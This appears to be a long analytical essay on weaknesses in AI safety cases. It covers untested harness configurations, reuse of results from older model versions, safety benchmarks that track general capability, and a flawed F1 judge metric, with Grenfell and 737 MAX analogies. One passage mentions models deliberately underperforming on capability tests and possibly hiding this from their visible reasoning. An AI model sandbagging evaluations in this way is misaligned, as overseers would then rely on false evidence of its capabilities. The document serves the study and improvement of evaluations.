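OpenAI had already found the likely cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With the reasoning preserved and the history condensed, Sol scored 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its products use. It has an interest in high scores on this benchmark, though ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same cause. In a safety case that argues a model lacks a capability, the developer instead needs a low score, which a poor harness produces.

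ARC Prize reasonably defends its Standard harness as a neutral way to compare models from different companies. A score from it is good evidence of how models rank, but poor evidence of the most a model can do. Even rankings go wrong when people compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, which the outlet itself had published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%.

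### Why developers test several variants

If no single set-up is the most capable at everything, a developer can test several and use the highest score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing the final release candidate along with several snapshots from different points in training, some with full safety training and some "helpful-only" variants without it. Some snapshots did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic's capability assessment considered every snapshot's scores, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever one scored highest.

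Testing the helpful-only variants, which lack safety training, helps distinguish ignorance from refusal. A model that refuses a question about growing a virus can score as low as one that doesn't know the answer, but if it does know, a user who finds a way around the refusals could get the answer. The variant may score higher than the released product would in ordinary use, but this difference doesn't undermine an inability claim, because a higher score makes the claim harder to support.

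Anthropic uses the final model for most other results, which suits claims about behaviour and safeguards, but a reader still has to check which variant produced each figure. Citing a helpful-only variant's willingness to help with an attack as evidence that the released model's safeguards are weak would be the same mistake as testing a model without a shell.

Taking the highest score protects only against differences between the configurations the developer tested. If every snapshot runs in the same poor harness, all the scores will be too low. The variants might also refuse tasks or deliberately do badly. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this, in which an AI model examined 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only variant. The commentary expresses doubt that developers can count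 on a model to reveal such behaviour in its visible reasoning.

### The Celotex fire test

RS5000, a combustible insulation foam made by Celotex, was behind Grenfell Tower's panels. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how Celotex obtained the fire test result it used to sell the foam for tall buildings. The test applies to a complete wall. Engineers build the wall on a rig, light a fire at its base, and measure how far the flames and heat spread.

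In February 2014, the testing organisation BRE burned a wall that had the foam behind cladding panels 8 millimetres thick. The flames rose over the top of the rig after 26 minutes, and the wall failed. A second wall passed in May. For that test, Celotex used panels 12 millimetres thick over most of the wall and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the level of the upper temperature sensors, where a reading above 600°C would have meant failure, and at the top of the rig, where the flames had escaped in February. It covered these boards with thinner panels to make the surface look as continuous as possible.

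BRE's report listed the components of the wall but left out the boards. Two BRE staff checked the report and missed the discrepancy, although one photograph clearly showed an unexplained white layer. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Celotex had deliberately concealed the boards from its customers and that the BRE officer in charge had known about them, which he denied.

In a fire test, a difference between the tested wall and the one on the building is harmless if the tested wall burns at least as readily. The boards made the tested wall safer than anything customers would build. If BRE had listed them, its report would have made a true measured claim, that a wall with these boards passed, and a careful reader could have seen that this did not show how a wall without them would perform. BRE left them out, which made the measured claim false and also hid its lack of relevance to the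 walls customers would build.

Celotex's marketing guide warned customers that the classification applied "only to the system as tested and detailed in the classification report". But the wall BRE detailed in the report differed from the one it had tested, so a customer who checked a building against the list of components would have been comparing it with an untested wall.

Celotex says that it commissioned another test in April 2018, of a wall as close as possible to the one in the report, and that this wall passed. If so, the company's claim about that wall was true, although the 2014 test had not established it. Neither test provides much evidence about Grenfell Tower, because the test panels were of a different, much less combustible type. The tower's outer panels had polyethylene cores, which the Inquiry identified as the main reason the flames spread so quickly.

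### What a justified difference looks like

Developers can fairly object that no test matches every deployment. Claude Opus 4.6 alone has four effort settings, and its customers write their own prompts and connect their own tools, so nobody could test every combination. Some mismatches are sensible precautions. Google left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks and five of the 81 challenges in one hacking benchmark because they needed internet access, which Google does not allow in these tests for security reasons.

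This is a good objection to requiring identical set-ups, but a safety case needs only a premise, stated and supported by the developer, that links the tested set-up to the one the claim is about. A good reason for changing the set-up doesn't show that the change is harmless. Google's security concern explains why the model had no internet access, but it doesn't show that the model would have scored no higher on the remaining tasks with access. A higher score would weaken a claim that the model lacks a capability, so the safety case needs a further argument that any difference is small.

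The easiest way to justify using results from a different configuration is to show whether the differences raised or lowered the score. A developer might write that it tested the model without refusals, with more tools than any customer can connect and with fifty attempts per task, and give evidence that these changes raised the score. That is enough for an inability claim, even though the tested system is unlike any product on sale.

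Where the direction is unknown or unfavourable, the developer can run a sample of tasks in both set-ups. Suppose the coding agent's company repeats 50 of its 500 tasks with the shell switched on, and no file outside the project folder disappears. It can then say, with 95% confidence, that such deletions happen in fewer than about 6% of tasks like these. It can't count the other 450 passes, because those runs had no shell and could not have failed in this way. To get the limit down to 0.6%, it would have to run all 500 tasks with the shell. If it had changed only the colours of the agent's menus, it would have good reason to expect the same behaviour, and could keep the original 500 results if a small sample confirmed this.

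A safety margin can also cover a difference in configuration, as long as the developer has measured how much that difference changes the score for the model and task in question. Suppose the danger threshold is 0.60, the model scores 0.20 in a simple harness, and a sample suggests that a better harness adds up to 0.15. The estimated score is then at most 0.35, which is low enough to support the inability claim. Using a 0.15 estimate from a test of another model would be unsafe, because the same tools can help one model far more than another.

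The remaining option is to narrow the claim. The company could say only that the agent leaves outside files alone when it has no shell, and sell the agent without one. But the restriction has to hold in practice. If customers can switch the shell on in a settings menu, many of them will use a configuration that was not tested.

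## Results and analyses from a superseded version

Developers keep changing products after testing them. Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so they reuse older results, often with good reason. A car maker, for example, does not need to repeat a crash test when it introduces a new paint colour. But a safety case that reuses old evidence depends on the premise that the evidence still applies after the change, and developers often leave that premise unsupported.

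### The argument for reuse

Suppose the coding agent's company has now run its tests on version 2.0 with the shell switched on, and no file outside the project folder disappeared. It wants to cite the result for version 2.1, which has the same tools and permissions. Written out in full, its argument has three premises:

1. Version 2.0 passed the tests.
2. The company knows what changed between version 2.0 and version 2.1.
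3. Those changes cannot make the agent more likely to delete files outside its folder.

Routine work produces evidence for the first two premises. Testers write a report, and engineers keep records of their changes, although these records will be incomplete if an outside supplier updates the underlying model without notice. Nobody produces evidence for the last premise, that the change had no effect, unless they set out to look for it. Developers tend to describe the change as "minor" or "incremental" instead, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Retraining the agent to ask fewer questions might alter the model only slightly and still remove the question that used to prevent a deletion.

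In conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that a change doesn't affect an earlier result. They trace which parts of the program use the altered code, and if the part that deletes files neither uses it nor shares data with it, the old result still applies. This rarely works for an AI model, because all of its answers depend on the same set of weights, and further training can change any of them. The company would have to compare how the two versions behave.

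Doubt about the no-effect premise also limits what the old tests can contribute. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that version 2.0 met the safety target and 90% confident that the changes did no harm. Her 5% and 10% doubts could add up to 15%, so she can count on only 85% confidence in version 2.1. If the company gives her no reason to believe the no-effect premise and she puts it at 50%, that figure falls to 45%, and further tests of version 2.0 could not raise it above 50%.

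### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a program called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds. A given movement has less effect at those speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

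Before the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing analysed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake and rated it "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and did not require the most rigorous kinds of failure analysis. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the simulator tests for the hazard analysis had never included a stabiliser movement of the full 2.5 degrees. It added that Boeing should have reconsidered the rating because repeated activations would have increased the crew's workload. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false activation, and 157 people died.

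The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any certification documents detailing a design change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. The engineers were therefore relying on an analysis of a design that Boeing had replaced.

The FAA later said that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruise. This no-effect premise is partly reasonable, because a movement of 2.5 degrees at low speed need not be more violent than one of 0.6 degrees at high speed. But it covers only the force of a single movement, not what happens when MCAS activates repeatedly while the pilots are close to the ground and dealing with other warnings. Updating the figure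 might not have prevented the accidents, since MCAS also depended on a single sensor and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly, but it would have given the engineers who reviewed the analysis a reason to question the rating.

### Kingspan's 2005 fire test

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report describes one such case involving K15, a combustible insulation foam made by Kingspan. Builders used a small amount of it at Grenfell Tower, alongside a Celotex product. In 2005 a wall containing K15 passed a large-scale fire test. Kingspan changed the foam's composition in 2006 but kept citing the 2005 test to sell it for tall buildings, without disclosing the change. It withdrew the test report only in October 2020.

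The 2005 result had a configuration gap from the beginning, because the tested wall was not typical of the walls builders put up. The change in the foam's composition added a version gap, because even a builder who copied the tested wall exactly would have been using a different foam.

Boeing lacked good evidence that its change had no effect, but Kingspan had evidence against its premise that the new foam would perform like the old. Walls containing the new foam failed badly in tests in 2007 and 2008. Because these were tests of whole walls, they did not prove that the foam was responsible, but they gave Kingspan a strong reason to find out before citing the older result again. The Inquiry concluded that Kingspan had knowingly misled the market. A customer with only the 2005 report could not have discovered the problem, because the product's name had not changed.

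### Near-final checkpoints

AI developers may keep training a model until shortly before its release, but thorough testing can take weeks, so they often begin testing on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. OpenAI (2024) published the system card for its reasoning model o1 on 5 December, the day of the release. The system card described the model used in OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that had already received safety training. METR had tested "an earlier checkpoint", and other outside testers had used various snapshots since October.

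A revised edition of the card made it clearer which version each test had used. The refusal tests were run on the release version, but the dangerous-capability tests and the outside red-teaming were run on the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI explained that the base model was the same, that the later changes were incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and that it had determined that the earlier results still applied. OpenAI therefore stated openly its premise that the changes did not affect the results, which many developers do not do. It supported this premise by describing the changes and did not provide a comparison of the two versions' scores.

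OpenAI's own results give a reason to doubt the premise. In hacking exercises with twelve attempts at each task, the near-final checkpoint did worse than o1-preview, the model it was to replace:

| Level of exercise | o1-preview | o1, near-final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% |
| College | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 16% | 13% |

OpenAI attributed the score gap between o1-preview and the o1 checkpoint largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It improved instruction-following before releasing o1 but kept the checkpoint's scores. If its explanation is right, the released model should have scored higher than the checkpoint. METR had seen a similar weakness and estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, some because the model had misused its tools.

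The reuse probably did not change the risk rating. OpenAI had also rated hacking risk as low for o1-preview, so the released o1 could have matched its predecessor at hacking and still received the same rating. That comparison supports the rating better than the description "near-final" does, but it does not cover the possibility that the released model outperformed o1-preview. OpenAI could have settled the question by repeating the hacking exercises, which numbered somewhat more than a hundred.

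Readers noticed the odd scores within days. thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes a reply from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who said that the dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon called the released model better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way" and said that these tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do. This defence weakens OpenAI's case, because a low score from a weaker model is poor evidence that a stronger one is harmless. thezvi also points out that a decision about safety needs an upper limit on capability, while OpenAI called its results a lower bound.

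The title of thezvi's article is nevertheless overstated, because the refusal results did come from the released model if the revised edition is accurate. thezvi also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although OpenAI had written otherwise. A careful reader made both mistakes, which suggests that the first edition identified the model versions poorly.

xAI disclosed less about a similar choice the following year. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations used "a near-final release checkpoint". It does not explain what changed afterwards or why the results still apply. xAI also carried over its earlier assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risk from Grok 4, a larger model.

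Results from a stronger model can be sound evidence about a weaker one. If Grok 4 cannot do something harmful and Grok 4 Fast is less capable in every relevant way, then Grok 4 Fast cannot do it either. xAI reports that Grok 4 Fast scored close to but below Grok 4 on its tests of potentially dangerous capabilities. The tests covered biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion, so they support this inference directly for hacking but only indirectly for radiological and nuclear risk.

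The Grok card also contains signs that xAI reused text along with results. In one sentence, xAI describes how it trained "Grok 4 Code", which is not the model the card is about. In another, xAI says that it uses the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to tell Grok 4 Fast to be honest. Later in the card, xAI says that the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception, so the earlier sentence describes some other system. The difference matters because adding such an instruction reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 0.47 to 0.21 in the model's reasoning mode.

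### Related models and later updates

A developer can also reuse evidence between models that it sells at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and published a system card for Thinking alone. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, criticised the omission. They had noticed a similar gap by accident, after spending $6,000 running biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did considerably better, and they could find no published safety results to compare it with.

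Readers pointed out that Pro was probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that runs several lines of reasoning and selects the best answer. On this view, the tests of Thinking already cover Pro, because a malicious customer could build something similar. The authors corrected their article and acknowledged that others had raised the issue about earlier Pro models, but maintained that tests should cover the most capable system on sale.

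Both sides have a point, because whether the Thinking results cover Pro depends on how OpenAI tested Thinking. They may well cover Pro if OpenAI gave Thinking many attempts and selected the best answer, but they may not if it took a single answer. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* quotes a sensible rule from OpenAI's card for GPT-5. OpenAI tested the Pro version of that model separately on biology because the basic version was already near the danger threshold and the extra computation could raise the score. Reusing results was therefore acceptable only if the basic version scored far enough below the threshold, and OpenAI would have had to show this for GPT-5.4.

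By autumn 2026, OpenAI was often publishing addenda, shorter documents that supplement an existing system card. In October, its *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna and another that added a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to the card for GPT-6 Astra. An addendum avoids repetition, but readers have to work out which results belong to the new model and which to the old one.

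Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed Terra in its highest category of hacking capability and kept the protections it had built for Astra. The rating needs little support from older evidence, since treating a model as dangerous is cautious. The claim that Astra's protections are good enough for Terra needs more, because a filter that catches one model's dangerous answers may miss another's that are worded differently. Terra also costs a tenth as much per token (a chunk of text) as Astra, so an attacker can afford about ten times as many attempts to get past the filter. Help Net Security reports good results for Terra against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, but these results do not show how well the protections stop Terra's own users from misusing it.

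OpenAI had handled an update more carefully in August. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) labels the models by month because some products kept using the July versions while ChatGPT moved to the August ones. OpenAI ran its safety and dangerous-capability tests on the August versions before giving them the same risk ratings as their predecessors. In the new tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm conversations than the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not see the same decline in trials with users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. It would have missed the discrepancy if it had reused the old model's results.

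Retesting helps outsiders only once they can see the results. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the new version with the 15 August version, appeared on 27 October. For more than three weeks, the published results described only the older version. OpenAI reported a large improvement, so the old figures probably made the product look worse than it was.

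### Tracing a published test to the model in use

To find a version gap, a reviewer has to know which version the developer tested and which one customers use. Two audits in 2026 examined whether outsiders can get this information.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that run models from several developers. They read public documents and used each company's API. For each developer, they took the latest safety evaluation and looked for a "chain of custody" from it to the model in service. The evaluation had to name the exact version tested, customers had to have access to that version, and the document had to describe the method well enough for someone to repeat it. They also asked whether an outsider could verify that the model answering a request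 was the one evaluated. They found no complete chain at any of the nine developers.

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in its API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 |
| Terms that allow outsiders to run benchmarks | 3 |
| The exact, usable name of the version it evaluated | 1 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

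The zero in the last row is less damning than it looks, because to pass, a company would have to let outsiders verify its model's weights, system prompt and filters, and companies that keep these secret have no simple way to do so. The row above is more informative, because a company can name the version it tested in one line of text. Only Anthropic did, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots.

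A model's name does not always identify its version. DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but customers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and nothing in the card connects the two.

One person scored all the companies in this audit, and a co-author then checked the evidence for the scores. The audit measures what companies disclose, so a low score does not show that a company secretly changed its model or lost track of its versions. A developer writing a safety case can consult its internal records, but a reviewer without access to them has to rely on what the developer reports.

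The other audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, covered seven developers and six hosting companies and reached the same result. None of the thirteen met its full criterion, which required a named version in the evaluation, a version label that customers can see, and an explanation of which changes lead to new tests. The auditors also ran four small experiments on live systems, one of which repeated the same prompts over 30 days. Behaviour varied with time, language and the company that hosted the model. The auditors could not tell what caused any of these differences, because no public record tied the systems to a particular tested version.

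Outside testing cannot fully replace such a record. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether outsiders can detect that a company has secretly substituted a cheaper model. It concludes that software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable when the company is trying to avoid detection.

### What makes reuse legitimate

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety requirements for air traffic control, CAP 670, include an objective called configuration consistency in their software section, SW01. It requires all the arguments and evidence for a program's safety to come from a known executable version, a known range of configuration data, and a known set of the specifications and other materials used to produce that version. An AI developer who followed the same rule would label every result with an exact identifier for the model, its system prompt and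 its filters.

With such a rule, anyone can list the changes by comparing the identifiers on the test report with those on the product. The list does not show whether the changes are harmless, so engineers carry out a change impact analysis. They identify which claims in the safety case each change could affect, then repeat the tests and analyses behind those claims. In the MCAS case, someone would have searched for every analysis that assumed 0.6 degrees. If the coding agent's company had retrained the model, nearly every claim about the agent's behaviour could be affected, and the company would have to decide which tests to repeat first.

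*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. The fixed set allows a direct comparison between versions, while the fresh one can expose problems that the familiar requests miss. The comparison uses a simple measure of drift:

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, g_old(x) is the type of outcome the old version chooses, such as answering, refusing or taking an action, and g_new(x) is the new version's choice. D is the probability that the two differ. If the coding agent's versions choose differently on 10 of 500 stored requests, the estimate of D is 2%, and the company's staff can inspect those ten changes, some of which may be improvements.

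A D of zero would not be enough to justify reuse here because, as *RADE* acknowledges, the measure misses changes within one type of outcome. Asked to "clear some space", version 2.0 might delete old files in the project folder, while version 2.1 might delete the family photographs. Both would count as taking an action, so the company would also have to compare which files each version deleted.

Developers can decide in advance which changes will require new tests, to avoid disputes just before a release over whether a change is "minor". Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers: a large shift in a capability or in refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require a public notice. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and warn that companies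 might tune their models to the trigger tests. For safety cases, a public notice seems too weak a response to a component change, since replacing a filter can invalidate a claim about safeguards even if the model is unchanged. A safety case could instead list the components that each claim depends on and require a new test when one of them changes.

Methods that compare versions of a model depend on those versions being distinct. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while people use them. Such a model could change after testing without anyone releasing an update, so its developer would need to repeat tests on a schedule or limit how far the model could change.

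Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (2020) that treating an old version's record as a cautious estimate for the new one can make an assessor overconfident, even when she is certain that the new system is more reliable. The error appears once she combines her beliefs about the old system with successful tests of the new one.

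Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that version 2.0 never deletes a stray file and a 50% chance that it deletes one in every ten tasks on average. She is certain that version 2.1 is at least as good. If version 2.0 never made this mistake, neither does version 2.1. If version 2.0 did, version 2.1 makes it in only one task in a hundred. Version 2.1 then completes 100 tasks without deleting a stray file.

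| Starting beliefs | Expected rate before the tests | Expected rate after 100 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from version 2.0 | 1 in 20 | About 1 in 380,000 |
| Correct for version 2.1 | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 370 |

Beliefs borrowed from the superseded version are more cautious before the tests but about a thousand times too optimistic afterwards. They assume that a faulty agent fails in one task in ten. Such an agent would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 tasks, so a reviewer who relies on these beliefs and sees no failures concludes that the agent must be flawless. But the improvement has made the remaining fault harder to find, because a faulty version 2.1 fails in only one task in a hundred and has about a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a mistake. To avoid this error, the reviewer has to write down how often version 2.1 might fail if it is better but still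 imperfect, and judge the new tests against that.

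## Benchmarks that measure something other than the claimed property

Suppose the coding agent's company reruns its refusal benchmark on version 2.1 with the shell switched on. The tested version and configuration now match the product as sold. The score still isn't evidence about whether the agent deletes files, because the benchmark measures how often it refuses requests.

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. They can't observe anxiety directly, so they infer it from answers to a questionnaire, and they need evidence that the answers reflect anxiety rather than something else, such as a wish to please. They call the property they want to measure the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects it. Constructs in AI safety include bias, honesty and willingness to refuse harmful requests.

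In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow from educational testing the principle that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself. An agent's refusal score, for example, may be an excellent measure of refusals. The mistake is to cite it as evidence that the agent is careful with files, on the assumption that an agent which refuses harmful requests is also careful with files. Benchmark names make such assumptions easy to miss, since a reader who sees a good result on a "bias benchmark" will probably assume that the model is unbiased.

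### Two checks on what a test measures

Researchers can use data to check whether a test measures the property in its name. If it does, its scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different properties (discriminant validity). The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out both checks in 1959.

For example, the company could write a new test of how carefully agents handle files, run it on twenty agents and rank them by score. If the test measures care, agents near the top should also delete few stray files in realistic trials. If the ranking instead matched the one from a mathematics exam, the company would have reason to suspect that its test measured general ability. The usual statistic for comparing two rankings is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are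 unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores simply follow general ability, and they say they were the first to do so systematically. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which came to about 71%. Then they compared the capability scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that researchers had treated as a test of alignment with human preferences.

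For comparison, Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.68 between pairs of capability benchmarks. This comparison makes MT-Bench look worse than it should, because MT-Bench was correlated with a combined score from twelve tests, which contains less noise than any single test. A typical capability benchmark would correlate with the combined score at roughly 0.84. Even so, MT-Bench behaves almost like another capability test. A company could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

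Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with research, and whether work labelled "safety" achieves anything that ordinary progress would not. A safety case has a different purpose. If more capable agents choose the right folder more often, they are safer in that respect, and a good test of file safety should correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. A high correlation is therefore a reason for a reviewer to ask whether the score could have risen while the claimed property stayed the same. They also point out that a low correlation does not guarantee quality. For example, a test that marked answers at random would not correlate with capability.

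### How well safety benchmarks agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks on a much larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", based on what its creators said it measured. They dropped four benchmarks because the better models' scores were too close to rank, and four more because the rankings seemed to depend on the format of the answers. They then compared the models' rankings on every pair of the remaining 48.

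Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed with each other. Correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were much lower, by 0.29 on average, and many for pairs labelled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" were near or below zero. Someone who chose between two models using one bias benchmark might therefore choose differently using another.

Capability benchmarks did poorly on the discriminant check, because tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as they did with each other. Safety benchmarks labelled "ethics", "bias", "privacy" and "unsafe behaviour" correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, though the average difference was only 0.04. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

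The design of a benchmark often mattered more than its subject. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. Among bias benchmarks, race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed better than gender scores from two different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. This weakens convergent evidence in general, because two tests can agree when both use multiple choice or both use another AI model to mark answers. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests are built differently.

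Refusal benchmarks did pass one discriminant check. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that reject harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal (correlation −0.42), so the two kinds of benchmark evidently measure different things, as intended.

### BBQ-accuracy and bias

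The result that most directly affects safety documents concerns BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias. Desai and colleagues quote an item in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to answer who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage gives no information about strength. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that misreads the passage or tends to pick a name whether or not the passage supports one.

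To test whether BBQ-accuracy, the share of correct answers, mostly reflects reasoning ability or bias, Desai and colleagues compared its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, using the absolute value of each correlation. The average was 0.15 higher for reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). It was also higher for reasoning benchmarks when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

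Developers often cite BBQ-accuracy. In a table of recent releases, Desai and colleagues list it as the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A new model may score higher than its predecessor because it is less biased or because it is better at noticing when a question has no answer.

There are two reasons for caution about this finding. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so BBQ-accuracy could correlate weakly with the others because the others are bad. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which influences scores on many kinds of test and could explain some of the link with reasoning. However, their method does not relabel every benchmark as a capability test. In their analysis, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fitted its own label far better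 than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

A model that scores high by answering "not answerable" throughout has not relied on stereotypes in those questions, and a developer can legitimately claim that. But a company might cite the score as evidence that its model treats men and women alike when it ranks job applicants. The ranking task has no "not answerable" option, so a model could recognise every trick question about John and Maria and still put John's application first. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often, but to use it for a claim about hiring, the company would still have to assume that the model's behaviour on the questions carries over to ranking applicants.

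### A good score from a judge that cannot judge

A benchmark can have suitable items but an unsuitable scoring formula. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's creators labelled 301 of them unsafe. A developer might cite a good result as evidence that a model can monitor an agent's activity and raise an alarm when something goes wrong.

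R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that is low if either quantity is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a judge that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are correct exactly as often as records are unsafe, so its precision is p, the share of unsafe items in the benchmark. Putting these into the formula gives:

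F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A judge that labels every record in R-Judge unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, because 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested on R-Judge scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The always-unsafe judge's score rises with the share of unsafe records and would be 0.95 if that share were 90%.

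F1 has this weakness because it gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record as harmless. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages the share of unsafe records and the share of harmless records that a model identifies correctly. The table compares the constant answer with two models from the study. Both models' recall and Llama-3.1-8B's F1 are calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures.

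| Judge | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records cleared | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 100% | 4% | About 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | About 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |

o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same F1 on R-Judge. But o3-mini is about 18 times as likely to call a record "unsafe" when it is unsafe as when it is harmless, while for Llama-3.1-8B the ratio is barely above 1. An "unsafe" label is therefore strong evidence that a record is unsafe if it comes from o3-mini, but almost worthless if it comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Since F1 hides this difference, a good score does not show that a model can tell safe records from unsafe ones. The developer has to report both error rates, which would also show that o3-mini misses nearly half of the unsafe records.

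The choice of scoring formula affects whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge exam, was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy, and only 0.16 for the share of harmless records cleared.

Balanced accuracy would still not justify a claim about how a model behaves, because a model that recognises danger in another agent's actions may not avoid it in its own. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out harmful tasks with tools and measures how much it completes. Llama-3.1-8B cleared the fewest harmless records of the 18 models compared, but had the best safety score on AgentHarm. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A weak agent can therefore score well by failing, and its score would be poor evidence about a more capable successor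 that is equally likely to attempt harmful tasks.

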